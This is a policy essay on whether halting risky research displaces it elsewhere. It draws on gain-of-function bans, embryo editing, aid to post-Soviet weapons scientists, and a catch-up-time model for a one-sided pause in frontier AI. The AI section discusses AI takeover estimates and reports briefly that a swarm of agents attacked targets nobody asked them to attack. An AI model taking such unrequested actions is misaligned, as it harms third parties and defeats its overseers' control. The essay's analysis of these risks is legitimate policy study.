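At least two prominent influenza projects appear to have been postponed. In 2019 it emerged that the health department's panel had approved work by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands. The pause had affected Fouchier's laboratory, though it was already abroad, because NIH was funding the work. A funding halt can therefore affect foreign laboratories that a national ban usually cannot.

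There is also little evidence of a shift to private funders. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for an experiment with a modified coronavirus, it replied that it had not needed NIH's permission because it had paid for the work itself. The dispute showed that privately funded research could easily escape federal review, but not that the scientists had used private money to avoid it.

There are reasons to expect less displacement from restricting gain-of-function research than from restricting stem cell research. Patients' groups and state governments wanted stem cell treatments and were willing to spend billions of dollars, but gain-of-function research has no comparable supporters. It also requires high-security laboratories, which are expensive and mostly depend on public money. Because the 2014 pause was meant to be temporary, researchers had a reason to wait. A permanent ban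 removes that reason, so the 2014–2017 pause may be a poor guide to what happens after 2026.

Even a little displacement could raise the expected harm if the new laboratory were much less safe. Suppose a halt stops ten equally risky projects and two of them move abroad. The expected harm rises only if those two become more than five times as risky. Laboratories differ in how well they contain viruses, but accidents are rare and often go unreported, so it is hard to say how common a fivefold difference is. Projects that foreign governments would have funded anyway do not count as displacement.

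### Insulin at Porton Down and the search for places to edit embryos

Research can also move to a stricter laboratory. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria to make insulin for people with diabetes. Scientists were still unsure how risky it was to combine DNA from different species, and US guidelines required the highest level of containment for this experiment. The group had no such laboratory at home, so it went to Porton Down, a British site originally built for research on chemical and biological weapons.

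The Harvard scientists had to follow much stricter safety procedures than usual, and their experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. A team working with the new company Genentech succeeded first, using DNA built from chemicals instead of taken from human cells. Under the guidelines, this method counted as less risky, so Genentech's team could work in an ordinary laboratory. The American rules therefore sent the Harvard group to a safer building and gave an advantage to the team whose method needed fewer precautions.

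Companies that want to edit the genes of human embryos have been looking outside the United States. Since 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which in practice rules it out in the country. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had been looking for countries that would allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive has said it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe before anyone uses it to produce a child.

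So far these companies have only planned to move, and no public evidence shows that any of them has started a pregnancy. If one did so in a country with little oversight, the relative harm could be well above 1. An editing mistake could affect a child for life and pass to later generations, and such a country might not require anyone to monitor the child's health.

The two cases differ mainly in whether American rules still applied to the researchers abroad. Gilbert's group went abroad to meet American safety requirements, while the embryo-editing companies would go to avoid a restriction that applies only inside the United States. A government can reduce the second kind of displacement by attaching conditions to its funding, as the 2026 pathogen policy does for foreign laboratories, but those conditions do not apply to a company funded by private investors.

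## Weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, tens of thousands of people who knew how to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost most of their income. Western governments feared that Iran, North Korea and other hostile states would hire these scientists, so they paid many of them to do civilian research at home. Few are known to have sold their skills abroad. The payments probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because most of the scientists had other reasons to stay and nobody can count secret transfers.

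Even a very low displacement rate could have done great harm here. A drilling rig does much the same work off Africa as it did in the Gulf of Mexico. But Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so one designer made little difference to the danger it posed, while the same person could matter a great deal to a country trying to build its first warhead. The relative harm of weapons work that moved might therefore have been far above 1.

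### Poverty in the weapons laboratories

On 14 February 1992 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. Its scientific director told him how badly off the staff were and gave him a list of products they could make if they had investors, such as artificial diamonds and fibre optics. David Hoffman, a reporter who was there, describes the visit in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010).

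State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Some scientists in the former Soviet republics earned as little as $7 a month, and others went unpaid for long periods. Glenn Schweitzer, who later ran the main Western aid programme, estimated that about 60,000 core specialists had developed weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. About 30,000 worked in aerospace, 20,000 in the nuclear field and 10,000 on chemical and biological weapons.

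The Soviet collapse was not a planned halt, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons laboratories open. The biological weapons programme came closer to a planned halt. In 1992 the Russian government confirmed that it had ended offensive research, though Western officials doubted that all of it had stopped. By the mid-1990s, half the staff had left Obolensk, a former centre of that research south of Moscow.

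### How the grants worked

Three days after his visit, Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which would pay weapons specialists to do civilian research without leaving home. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement that year, but it did not take effect until March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

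The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) explains how the center's grants worked. Scientists proposed a civilian project, often with a named Western partner. Russian officials screened the proposal, and each funding country reviewed it. The United States paid only for projects in which at least 60 percent of the staff had weapons experience. Grant holders had to report every quarter and submit to audits, which caused friction at nuclear laboratories because some of the equipment was in secret areas.

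Finding a useful civilian project could take several attempts. Victor Vyshinsky's group in Moscow, which had tested cruise missiles in wind tunnels, tried to sell a way of drying timber and then a method for predicting floods, and both failed. The ISTC eventually paid the group to study the turbulence that aircraft leave behind near airports.

By March 1996 the ISTC was paying about 12,500 scientists and engineers for, on average, half their working time. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* reports that by the time Russia left, about 74,000 people had taken part in some 2,760 projects costing more than $860 million. That is about $11,600 per person. The participants outnumber Schweitzer's 60,000, but many had no weapons experience, so the grants may not have reached everyone who mattered.

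A sister centre in Ukraine did similar work, and the US Department of Energy ran programmes that connected Russian weapons laboratories with American ones. The financier George Soros paid for emergency grants to scientists doing basic research.

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010. Russian officials said the centre had served its purpose and the country could look after its own security (Schweitzer, 2012). They had also long complained about the centre's tax-free status (WMD Junction, *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*). Russia had left by 2015, and the ISTC moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration ordered the United States to leave the Ukrainian centre (Euromaidan Press, *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*, 2026).

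### What scientists said they would do

The best-known evidence that Western grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005, *International Security*), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

Half the scientists had received a Western grant. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, an account of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12 percent of them would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of those who had never applied or whose applications had failed. The lecture's overall figure of 21 percent does not quite fit, since two equal groups at 12 and 25 percent would average 18.5. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while previous weapons work made no difference.

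Ball concluded that the programmes worked. The difference between scientists with Western grants and those without is large, but the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists with Western contacts may have been more likely to win one, and they may also have preferred a job in the United States to one in Iran whether or not they won. The survey does rule out the explanation that grants merely identified better scientists, who were less willing to go. If that were true, holders of Russian grants would also have been less willing, and they were not. But Western contacts could still explain the difference, because a scientist doesn't need them to win a Russian grant.

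The survey also missed the people Western governments worried about most. The ministry in charge of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories refused to let the researchers in, so the researchers chose other institutes whose work could be relevant to weapons. The interviews took place in 2002 and 2003, a decade after the worst of the crisis. The US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work.

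Saying yes did not commit anyone to anything. A biologist who would have taken an ordinary university job in Damascus counted as willing, even if he would have refused to work on weapons. If a fifth of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had given the same answer, about 12,000 people would have been open to an offer. The public record contains only a few cases of anyone accepting such an offer.

### What an emergency grant changed

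Soros's grants let researchers study what scientists did rather than what they said. In 1993 his foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to each scientist who applied and had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. More than 28,000 scientists received a grant. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) used the three-paper cut-off to estimate the grants' effects. The figures below come from a 2011 draft of the study, so the published ones may differ.

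Ganguli compared scientists on either side of the cut-off for a grant. All of them had published three papers, but only those whose oldest paper had appeared in 1988, rather than 1987, qualified. The two groups were otherwise very similar. Comparing all grant recipients with all non-recipients would have been misleading, because the recipients had published more to begin with.

| | Oldest paper in 1987 | Oldest paper in 1988 |
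|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 386 | 543 |
| Received a grant | 11% | 26% |
| Still publishing in 1998–2002 | 50% | 55% |

Many people who qualified never applied, and the records contain some errors, so being on the qualifying side of the cut-off raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. It raised the share still publishing by about 6 points. If the grants caused the whole difference, they raised the extra recipients' chance of still publishing by 6 ÷ 0.15, or about 40 points. Ganguli's full analysis, which covers 2,602 scientists and allows for trends on each side of the cut-off, gives 41 points, with a standard error of 17.

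This effect is surprisingly large for $500, and the margin of error is wide. The grants had no clear effect on who was still publishing in 1994–1997, which is odd for emergency money. Most of the later effect came from scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer other jobs and funders to turn to.

The results for emigration are less clear. The grants had no statistically detectable effect overall, but they seemed to cut emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists in Moscow who kept publishing. That estimate is hard to take literally, because only about a tenth of the scientists near the cut-off who kept publishing ever published from a foreign address. The abstract of the published article mentions the effects on publications and on staying in science, but not the effect on emigration.

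A second grant had the opposite effect. To keep science going at home, the foundation gave about 2,000 top scientists $1,000 each to share with their research teams. These scientists became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar ones who just missed out. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad later.

These results apply only indirectly to weapons specialists. The recipients did basic research, and Ganguli tracked them through their publications. Someone who took a secret job in a weapons programme, in Russia or abroad, would have stopped publishing, so publication records could not distinguish them from someone who had left science for ordinary work.

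### Where the scientists went

Most of the scientists who left their laboratories went to Western countries or into other kinds of work. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s (Ganguli 2014, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*). *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Ganguli) found that emigrants tended to be younger than those who stayed and to have published more. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left to become traders and handymen in Russian cities.

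Some knowledge reached countries of concern. Hoffman writes that there is evidence that Russian engineers helped Iran's missile programmes. In 2011 Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme. He denied it and said his work at the laboratory had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

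About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. A Pentagon official quoted in *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might be developing such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He reportedly got no reply.

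Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without moving abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that by the late 1990s the danger came increasingly from foreigners who studied weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Grants that reward scientists for staying in their own country do little to prevent this, because scientists can teach foreign students there.

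### Whether most would have stayed anyway

The timing suggests that poverty alone was not enough to cause an exodus. Weapons scientists became poor in 1992, and the ISTC did not make its first grants until 1994. Those two years were their best chance to leave for Iran or North Korea, but there is no sign that large numbers went. Some may have waited, however, because Baker and Yeltsin had promised help.

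By 1995, research funding at Arzamas-16, the other laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, had fallen to about a quarter of its 1980s level, yet the laboratory had barely reduced its scientific staff. The ISTC was paying about 1,200 of the laboratory's scientists for half their time, equivalent to 600 full-time jobs at a laboratory with 20,000 staff, so the grants cannot explain why nearly everyone else stayed. People also stayed because the city was remote and closed to outsiders, the government allowed very little emigration, and there were few jobs elsewhere in Russia.

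The grants may have mattered more in places with looser controls, such as Obolensk. Russian government funding later served much of the same purpose. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) noted that the government was by then paying nuclear scientists regularly, which it had often failed to do in the 1990s.

The money may still have been well spent. The National Research Council warned that serious damage could come from one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project. At $11,600 a person, the programme was good value if it stopped even one such transfer. But as Hoffman points out, the ISTC knew how many scientists it had helped but not how many it had missed, so nobody can say whether it stopped any.

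### Whether the grants kept weapons institutes alive

In 1995 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, raised a different objection. Most scientists with ISTC grants still worked for weapons institutes, and the grants often paid for only part of their time, so they could spend the rest working on weapons.

ISTC officials replied that they wanted to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge, and had never meant to end all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. The National Research Council's committee found no evidence that the centre's money had paid for military work, and thought part-time support was desirable.

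That answers the accusation of misuse but not the broader problem. If foreigners pay half the staff's salaries for civilian work, an institute can keep people it would otherwise have to let go and put them back on weapons later, even when every dollar is spent as intended. The effect was probably small at Arzamas-16. But at some of the institutes the committee visited, the ISTC provided between 10 and 50 percent of the budget, which could easily have decided whether a group survived.

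The funders accepted a somewhat stronger Russian weapons establishment in exchange for a lower chance that its knowledge would spread. This trade was reasonable in the 1990s if the spread of that knowledge would have been as harmful, relative to a stronger Russian establishment, as they feared.

### What a scientist cannot take along

A weapons specialist who emigrates takes tacit skill, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down, such as judging whether a test result looks wrong or guessing why equipment keeps failing. This skill makes the specialist more useful than a stolen document. But the specialist leaves behind the laboratory, the materials and the colleagues who knew the rest of the job.

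Soviet secrecy limited what each weapons scientist knew. Scientists often knew very little about the work in neighbouring laboratories, let alone in other cities. A country that hired one of them gained expertise in only a narrow part of a very large programme, and it still had to find the materials, the factories and experts in the other parts.

Ganguli's study of the team grants gives a rough idea of how much scientists depend on colleagues. When the foundation funded a team, its leader published about 8 percent more. The effect is modest and the study concerns basic research, but losing an entire team and its equipment would presumably do far more damage than going without a small grant.

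Counting the people who leave tends to overstate how much of a weapons programme has moved. If 1 percent of the staff scatter to different countries, each country probably gains much less than 1 percent of the programme's capability. This is the main reason to think that their dispersal does less harm than one would expect from the number who emigrate.

The argument is weaker when the new employer already has most of what it needs. Fuchs was so useful to the Soviet Union because it had its own physicists and could build its own factories. If a country has a working missile programme and one unsolved problem, a single engineer who has solved that problem before may save it years.

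It is also weaker for biology. The National Research Council notes that biological weapons research relies entirely on technologies that also have civilian uses, so a scientist could find suitable equipment in many countries. Foreigners who train at a weapons institute also avoid part of the problem, because they can practise on its equipment and learn from a whole team.

For these reasons, the money should have gone first to the people whose skills would be most useful without their old institutes, probably the biologists. But in 1995 only 7 percent of scientists with ISTC grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons, although such people made up a sixth of Schweitzer's 60,000.

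## The case for and against a one-sided pause in frontier AI

The main argument against a one-sided pause is that the AI companies most willing to stop building dangerous models are probably the most careful ones, so if they stop alone, less careful companies may take the lead. This argument is correct under some conditions, but it fails when the rivals are far enough behind, or nearly as safe as the leader, so that the time gained outweighs the extra danger. There are rough estimates of how far behind the rivals are, but views on how much more dangerous they would be are mostly opinion.

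Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lead this work, and Chinese companies are some way behind. Some developers, including several in China, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

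A pause would stop companies from training more capable models. People could still use existing models, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. A pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen, such as a group of AI systems escaping human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, lectured on this danger in a series published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Other informed people give much lower figures, and there are no past takeovers to show which estimate is right.

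### From the 2023 letter to "Against SURA"

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The displacement argument appeared almost at once. One commenter in the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from that year's debate, wrote that a halt by a single company or country would do little about the race and would favour "the least responsible actors". Another worry in the same discussion was that progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI arrives later but people have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage.

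Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a different objection to the 2023 proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra time from a pause would have been of little use. He compares studying those models to prevent deception or loss of control to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

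Companies also began to write the displacement argument into their own rules. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a critic's list of the company's broken promises and disappointing decisions, which includes this change. But if the displacement argument is right, the condition about a lead is reasonable, because a company with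 no lead gains no time by stopping.

By the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

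The rival country people usually have in mind is China. President Trump's government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Amodei wants much more caution than Trump does, but he also thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The most detailed recent version of the argument is *Against SURA*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in autumn 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander uses it for the view that companies worried about AI should stop developing it even if their rivals continue, worried employees should quit, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

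Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his post, Alexander thinks this probably won't happen, and that people who care about safety also need a Plan C for a world in which the race continues. A one-sided pause might help Plan A by raising awareness, but it would also take the most safety-minded companies and employees out of the race, which would be disastrous if Plan A failed. Alexander thinks it may even reduce the chance of a global pause.

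Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), calls for the careful companies to race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Plan C therefore includes a pause too, and Alexander and his critics disagree largely about when the careful companies should pause and whether they can be trusted to do it later.

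### A test based on catch-up time

The net-harm test works for barrels of oil, but the danger from frontier AI may depend on who reaches a certain capability first and how well prepared they are. A better test for AI compares the risk if the leader gets there first with the risk if its nearest rival does.

Let the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe be *L* and the rival's be *R*. The catch-up time, counted in months from the leader's stop, is *T*. Suppose that safety work and better preparation reduce the rival's risk by *g* percentage points in each of those months. The leader's stop then raises total risk only if

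*R* − *g* × *T* > *L*

In an invented example, the leader's risk is 20 percent, the rival's is 25 percent, and each month the rival takes to catch up lowers the rival's risk by one point. If catching up takes four months, the rival's risk falls to 21 percent, and the stop has made things slightly worse. If it takes six, the risk falls to 19 percent, and the stop has helped. The break-even point is five months, the difference between the two risks divided by the monthly reduction.

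The answer changes quickly with the inputs. This table gives the catch-up time, in months, beyond which stopping reduces risk:

| Points gained per month | Rival 2 points riskier | Rival 5 points riskier | Rival 10 points riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Two people can agree on the argument and still reach opposite conclusions about a particular company. Someone who believes that rivals are much more dangerous, and that a few months of safety research achieve little, should oppose a one-sided stop even if the leader is a year ahead, but a person who sees little difference between the companies should support one even if the lead is only a few months.

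The test also favours carrying on because it treats the leader's 20 percent as the total risk if the leader continues, although the rival will probably build its own system anyway. If both build systems and their risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, so the total risk is 40 percent. If the leader stops, the total risk is at most the rival's 25 percent, even if nobody gains any time.

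Carrying on can be safer than stopping, but only if the leader's success makes the rival's system much less dangerous. It might do so if, as Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In the example, though, the leader's success would have to reduce the rival's risk from 25 to about 6 percent to match the result of stopping with no time gained, or to about 1 percent if stopping gains four months. A system that only finds software flaws faster than attackers can is unlikely to offer that much protection.

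Alexander is far more optimistic about what a leader could achieve. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he gave a really good version of Plan C a 90 percent or greater chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it extremely hard to believe that one side with a lead of 6 to 12 months could solve AI safety alone and that the danger would then be over. Alexander replied that he had roughly halved his overall estimate of a 25 percent chance of doom, because a really good Plan C would be a much better world than the one he expected. The test depends only on the difference between those figures and the risk after a one-sided stop, which neither man estimated.

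### How far behind the rivals are

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in describing these leads as short, because he was explaining why Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model was a large sacrifice, and a short lead makes the sacrifice look larger. But it also makes Anthropic's position look fragile, which he has little reason to exaggerate.

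If these figures are about right, a single American company that stops gains at most a few months before another American company reaches the same point, which is too little on the invented numbers above. If all the American companies stopped, they would gain 6 to 12 months. That is more than enough if Chinese developers are 5 points riskier, but too little if they are 15 points riskier.

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag of Chinese models is also a rough guide to the lag of open-weight models. A dangerous open-weight model is a worse replacement than a closed one, because anyone can run it and users can remove its safeguards. But open-weight developers will eventually reach today's frontier even if the leaders don't pause. Open-weight models are therefore an argument against a one-sided pause only if the leaders' further work makes society better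 able to cope with them. Otherwise, that work just makes the frontier more dangerous, and open-weight models follow.

These lags are hard to measure. In *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), a podcast discussion from September 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for months, so outsiders can compare only released models. A company that holds back a finished model looks as if it is behind, and its rivals look closer than they are.

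The lag between two companies while both are advancing is also different from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Followers learn from the leader by reading its publications, seeing which approaches work, and sometimes training their own models on the outputs of its released models, which is known as distillation. A follower that relies on copying has less to copy once the leader stops.

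This could change the result of the test. Suppose a rival is four months behind while it can follow the leader but would need six months to cover the same distance alone. In the earlier example, the risk after a stop is then 19 percent instead of 21, so stopping helps. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's attempt to lead induces other companies to race. If he is right, the leader's own speed causes part of the competition that makes stopping seem dangerous.

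However, a rival with a good model of its own may need much less help from the leader than it would have in 2023, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei thinks this has made AI progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If so, being six months behind would mean a larger gap in capability than it used to, but a rival with strong AI researchers of its own might also close that gap faster.

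### How much safer the leader is

The displacement argument assumes that the company that pauses is safer than the one that replaces it. Most of the evidence for this is about culture and intentions. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that OpenAI's problems clearly run deeper. One of his examples is David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought the company was not nearly careful enough. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its model Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

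But Mowshowitz also finds Anthropic's understanding of the problem "woefully insufficient". A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei admits that similar incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, though less severely. A company can care more about safety than its competitors and still reduce its own risk by only a point or two, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. In that case the break-even catch-up time is short.

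The safety of the worst rival matters less than the safety of the one that would take the lead, just as dirty producers with no room to expand mattered less in the oil studies. If Anthropic stopped, the new leader would probably be OpenAI or Google rather than the least careful company. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it (Shapira, in *Special Report*). That makes him an unlikely example of the reckless competitor in the argument, although it is easy to say you would pause if everyone else did.

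The gap in risk may grow over time, however. If the two or three safest companies all stop, the next company could be much less safe. The gap therefore depends on how many companies stop as well as which one stops first.

Buterin mainly objects that companies estimate this gap for themselves. He compares Alexander's Plan C with a much cruder nationalist argument for beating foreign competitors and concludes that they amount to the same plan. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. People in other companies and countries can reason the same way.

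Suppose two companies apply the catch-up test, and each puts its own risk at 20 percent and the other's at 25. With four months between them, each concludes that it should keep going even if the other would be willing to stop. They cannot both be right about who is safer. If both risks are actually 25 percent, either company would reduce the total risk by stopping, but neither does. An outside estimate of each company's risk would be more useful than the company's own sincere estimate, because a company can mean well and still overrate its safety.

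*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes several analogies from Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander would like a world without war or nuclear weapons, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He argues that if bargaining fails, the next step should not be to press the better side to give up.

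Ben Pace answers with cases in which the better side's weapon endangers everyone. In one, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can disarm another country doing the same. Alexander's analogies fit best if the main danger comes from the rival, and Pace's if a careful company's own system could also cause a disaster. The hypothetical leader in the test has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That is much closer to Pace's case than to Alexander's example of Ukraine's army, which poses no such risk to its own country.

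### What a paused company leaves for its rivals

In an ordinary market, rivals expand because a halt raises the price. When an AI company holds back, its rivals can instead win over customers, investors and the best researchers every week, Rodriguez writes. This would give the rivals more money for training, but they may already be training as fast as they can.

A rival cannot quickly buy the computing power to do a paused company's work on top of its own, because very few manufacturers can make advanced AI chips and a new factory takes years to build. The paused company can keep its chips and use them to serve customers or do safety research, but if it cancels its orders, the chips will probably go to its rivals. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Long contracts could keep capacity away from competitors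 for a while, much as leases kept drilling rigs in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. But investors may not pay for idle capacity for long, and a firm that had lost its income would have to give it up.

A halt could speed up the rest of the field if it disperses the company's staff. If a company closes its research teams, some of the researchers will probably go to competitors and take unpublished methods that a rival would otherwise have had to discover. Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists partly to prevent something similar, and an AI company could more easily afford to keep its researchers.

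In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a pausing company should move its people to product work and to alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Staff who improve products would keep bringing in money and customers, which partly answers the objection that a pause would ruin the company. Anthropic has tried moving staff to alignment on a small scale. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company says it has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Some researchers who want to build the most capable models would still leave, and those are the people a rival would most like to hire.

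Quitting has a different effect from a company-wide pause. When a safety researcher resigns, the company loses their work and the race continues. Alexander's worry is strongest here, especially for people whose work makes models safer. Mowshowitz thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm have clearly helped to change public opinion. He accepts that the remaining companies would be more dangerous if everyone who cared about safety left. But he argues that one more resignation is different, and that it is unclear whether it would help or harm.

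This distinction between total and marginal effects applies to companies too. Knowing the effect of removing all careful developers is not enough to estimate the effect of removing one of them for a month. Mowshowitz also rejects the moral argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because others will build it anyway. That objection does not depend on the test's estimates, so someone who shares it could favour stopping even if doing so slightly raised the expected risk.

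### Pausing on condition that others follow

Irving argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a one-sided pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its capability research, or at least its largest training runs, and invites others to do the same. If others do not follow, the company resumes training.

This changes the calculation, because the company gives up only part of its lead. If it is four months ahead and pauses for two while its rivals continue, it restarts two months ahead of the nearest one. On the earlier numbers, two months of safety work would have reduced its own risk from 20 to 18 percent, and the more dangerous rival would never have taken the lead. A pause shorter than the time rivals need to catch up cannot put one of them ahead, unless the company loses so many customers or researchers that it can't resume at its old speed.

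The possibility that others follow can justify a longer pause too. Suppose that stopping for good would raise the total risk from 20 to 21 percent if rivals carry on, but that a coordinated halt would bring it down to 10. If *p* is the chance that a one-sided stop leads to a coordinated one, the expected risk is

10*p* + 21(1 − *p*)

This is below 20 percent whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A stop that would backfire by itself can therefore be a good bet even if rivals probably won't join it. The calculation assumes that the stop causes the agreement. If governments were going to impose a halt anyway, the company cannot count the benefit of that halt as a reason to stop.

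Nobody has a good estimate of *p*. Mowshowitz expects modest steps of this kind to make a global pause more likely, while Alexander thinks the whole strategy may make one less likely. A company that stops shows that it believes its own warnings, which could persuade a government. But a company that falls behind after stopping has less influence over its competitors and less to offer in a bargain. Both effects are plausible and probably depend on how visible the pause is and how quickly the company asks others to respond.

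A company could instead promise to pause only after its rivals have agreed to do the same. It would give up nothing in the meantime, but Irving thinks such a promise is not necessarily easier to get than a one-sided pause. The company would have to decide whether its rivals had really stopped, based on ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than writing a definition that fits every company.

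Irving's plan has a similar difficulty with ending the pause, because the company has to decide when its rivals have failed to follow. A competitor could say it is interested and ask for several weeks of talks while it keeps training. The plan is safer if the company sets a fixed date for resuming, well before rivals could catch up, than if it makes a general promise to see how others react.

A company that pauses now, even briefly, uses up months of its lead that it cannot use later. If Plan C is right that the final months before extremely capable AI are the most valuable, a company should save its lead for them. Amodei's point about 2023 supports waiting until models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something from them, but he thinks they now are, and writes that today's models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. Christiano also thinks developers should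 probably slow down now, because the security and governance needed to stop later don't yet exist. A company that saves its lead for the final months also has to recognize when they have arrived, and to stop when continuing looks most profitable.

### One company, one country or everyone

The best case for pausing looks different depending on who takes part:

| Who pauses | Who could take the lead | Catch-up time |
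|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | A few months at most (Amodei) |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months (Amodei) |
| All developers able to continue | A secret project, or a developer outside the agreement | Unknown |

A law can stop every company in a country at once. In the United States, this would keep the companies' relative positions roughly the same, so the second-best company would not overtake the best one and none would have to sacrifice its business for the others. The main remaining objection is that a Chinese developer could get ahead.

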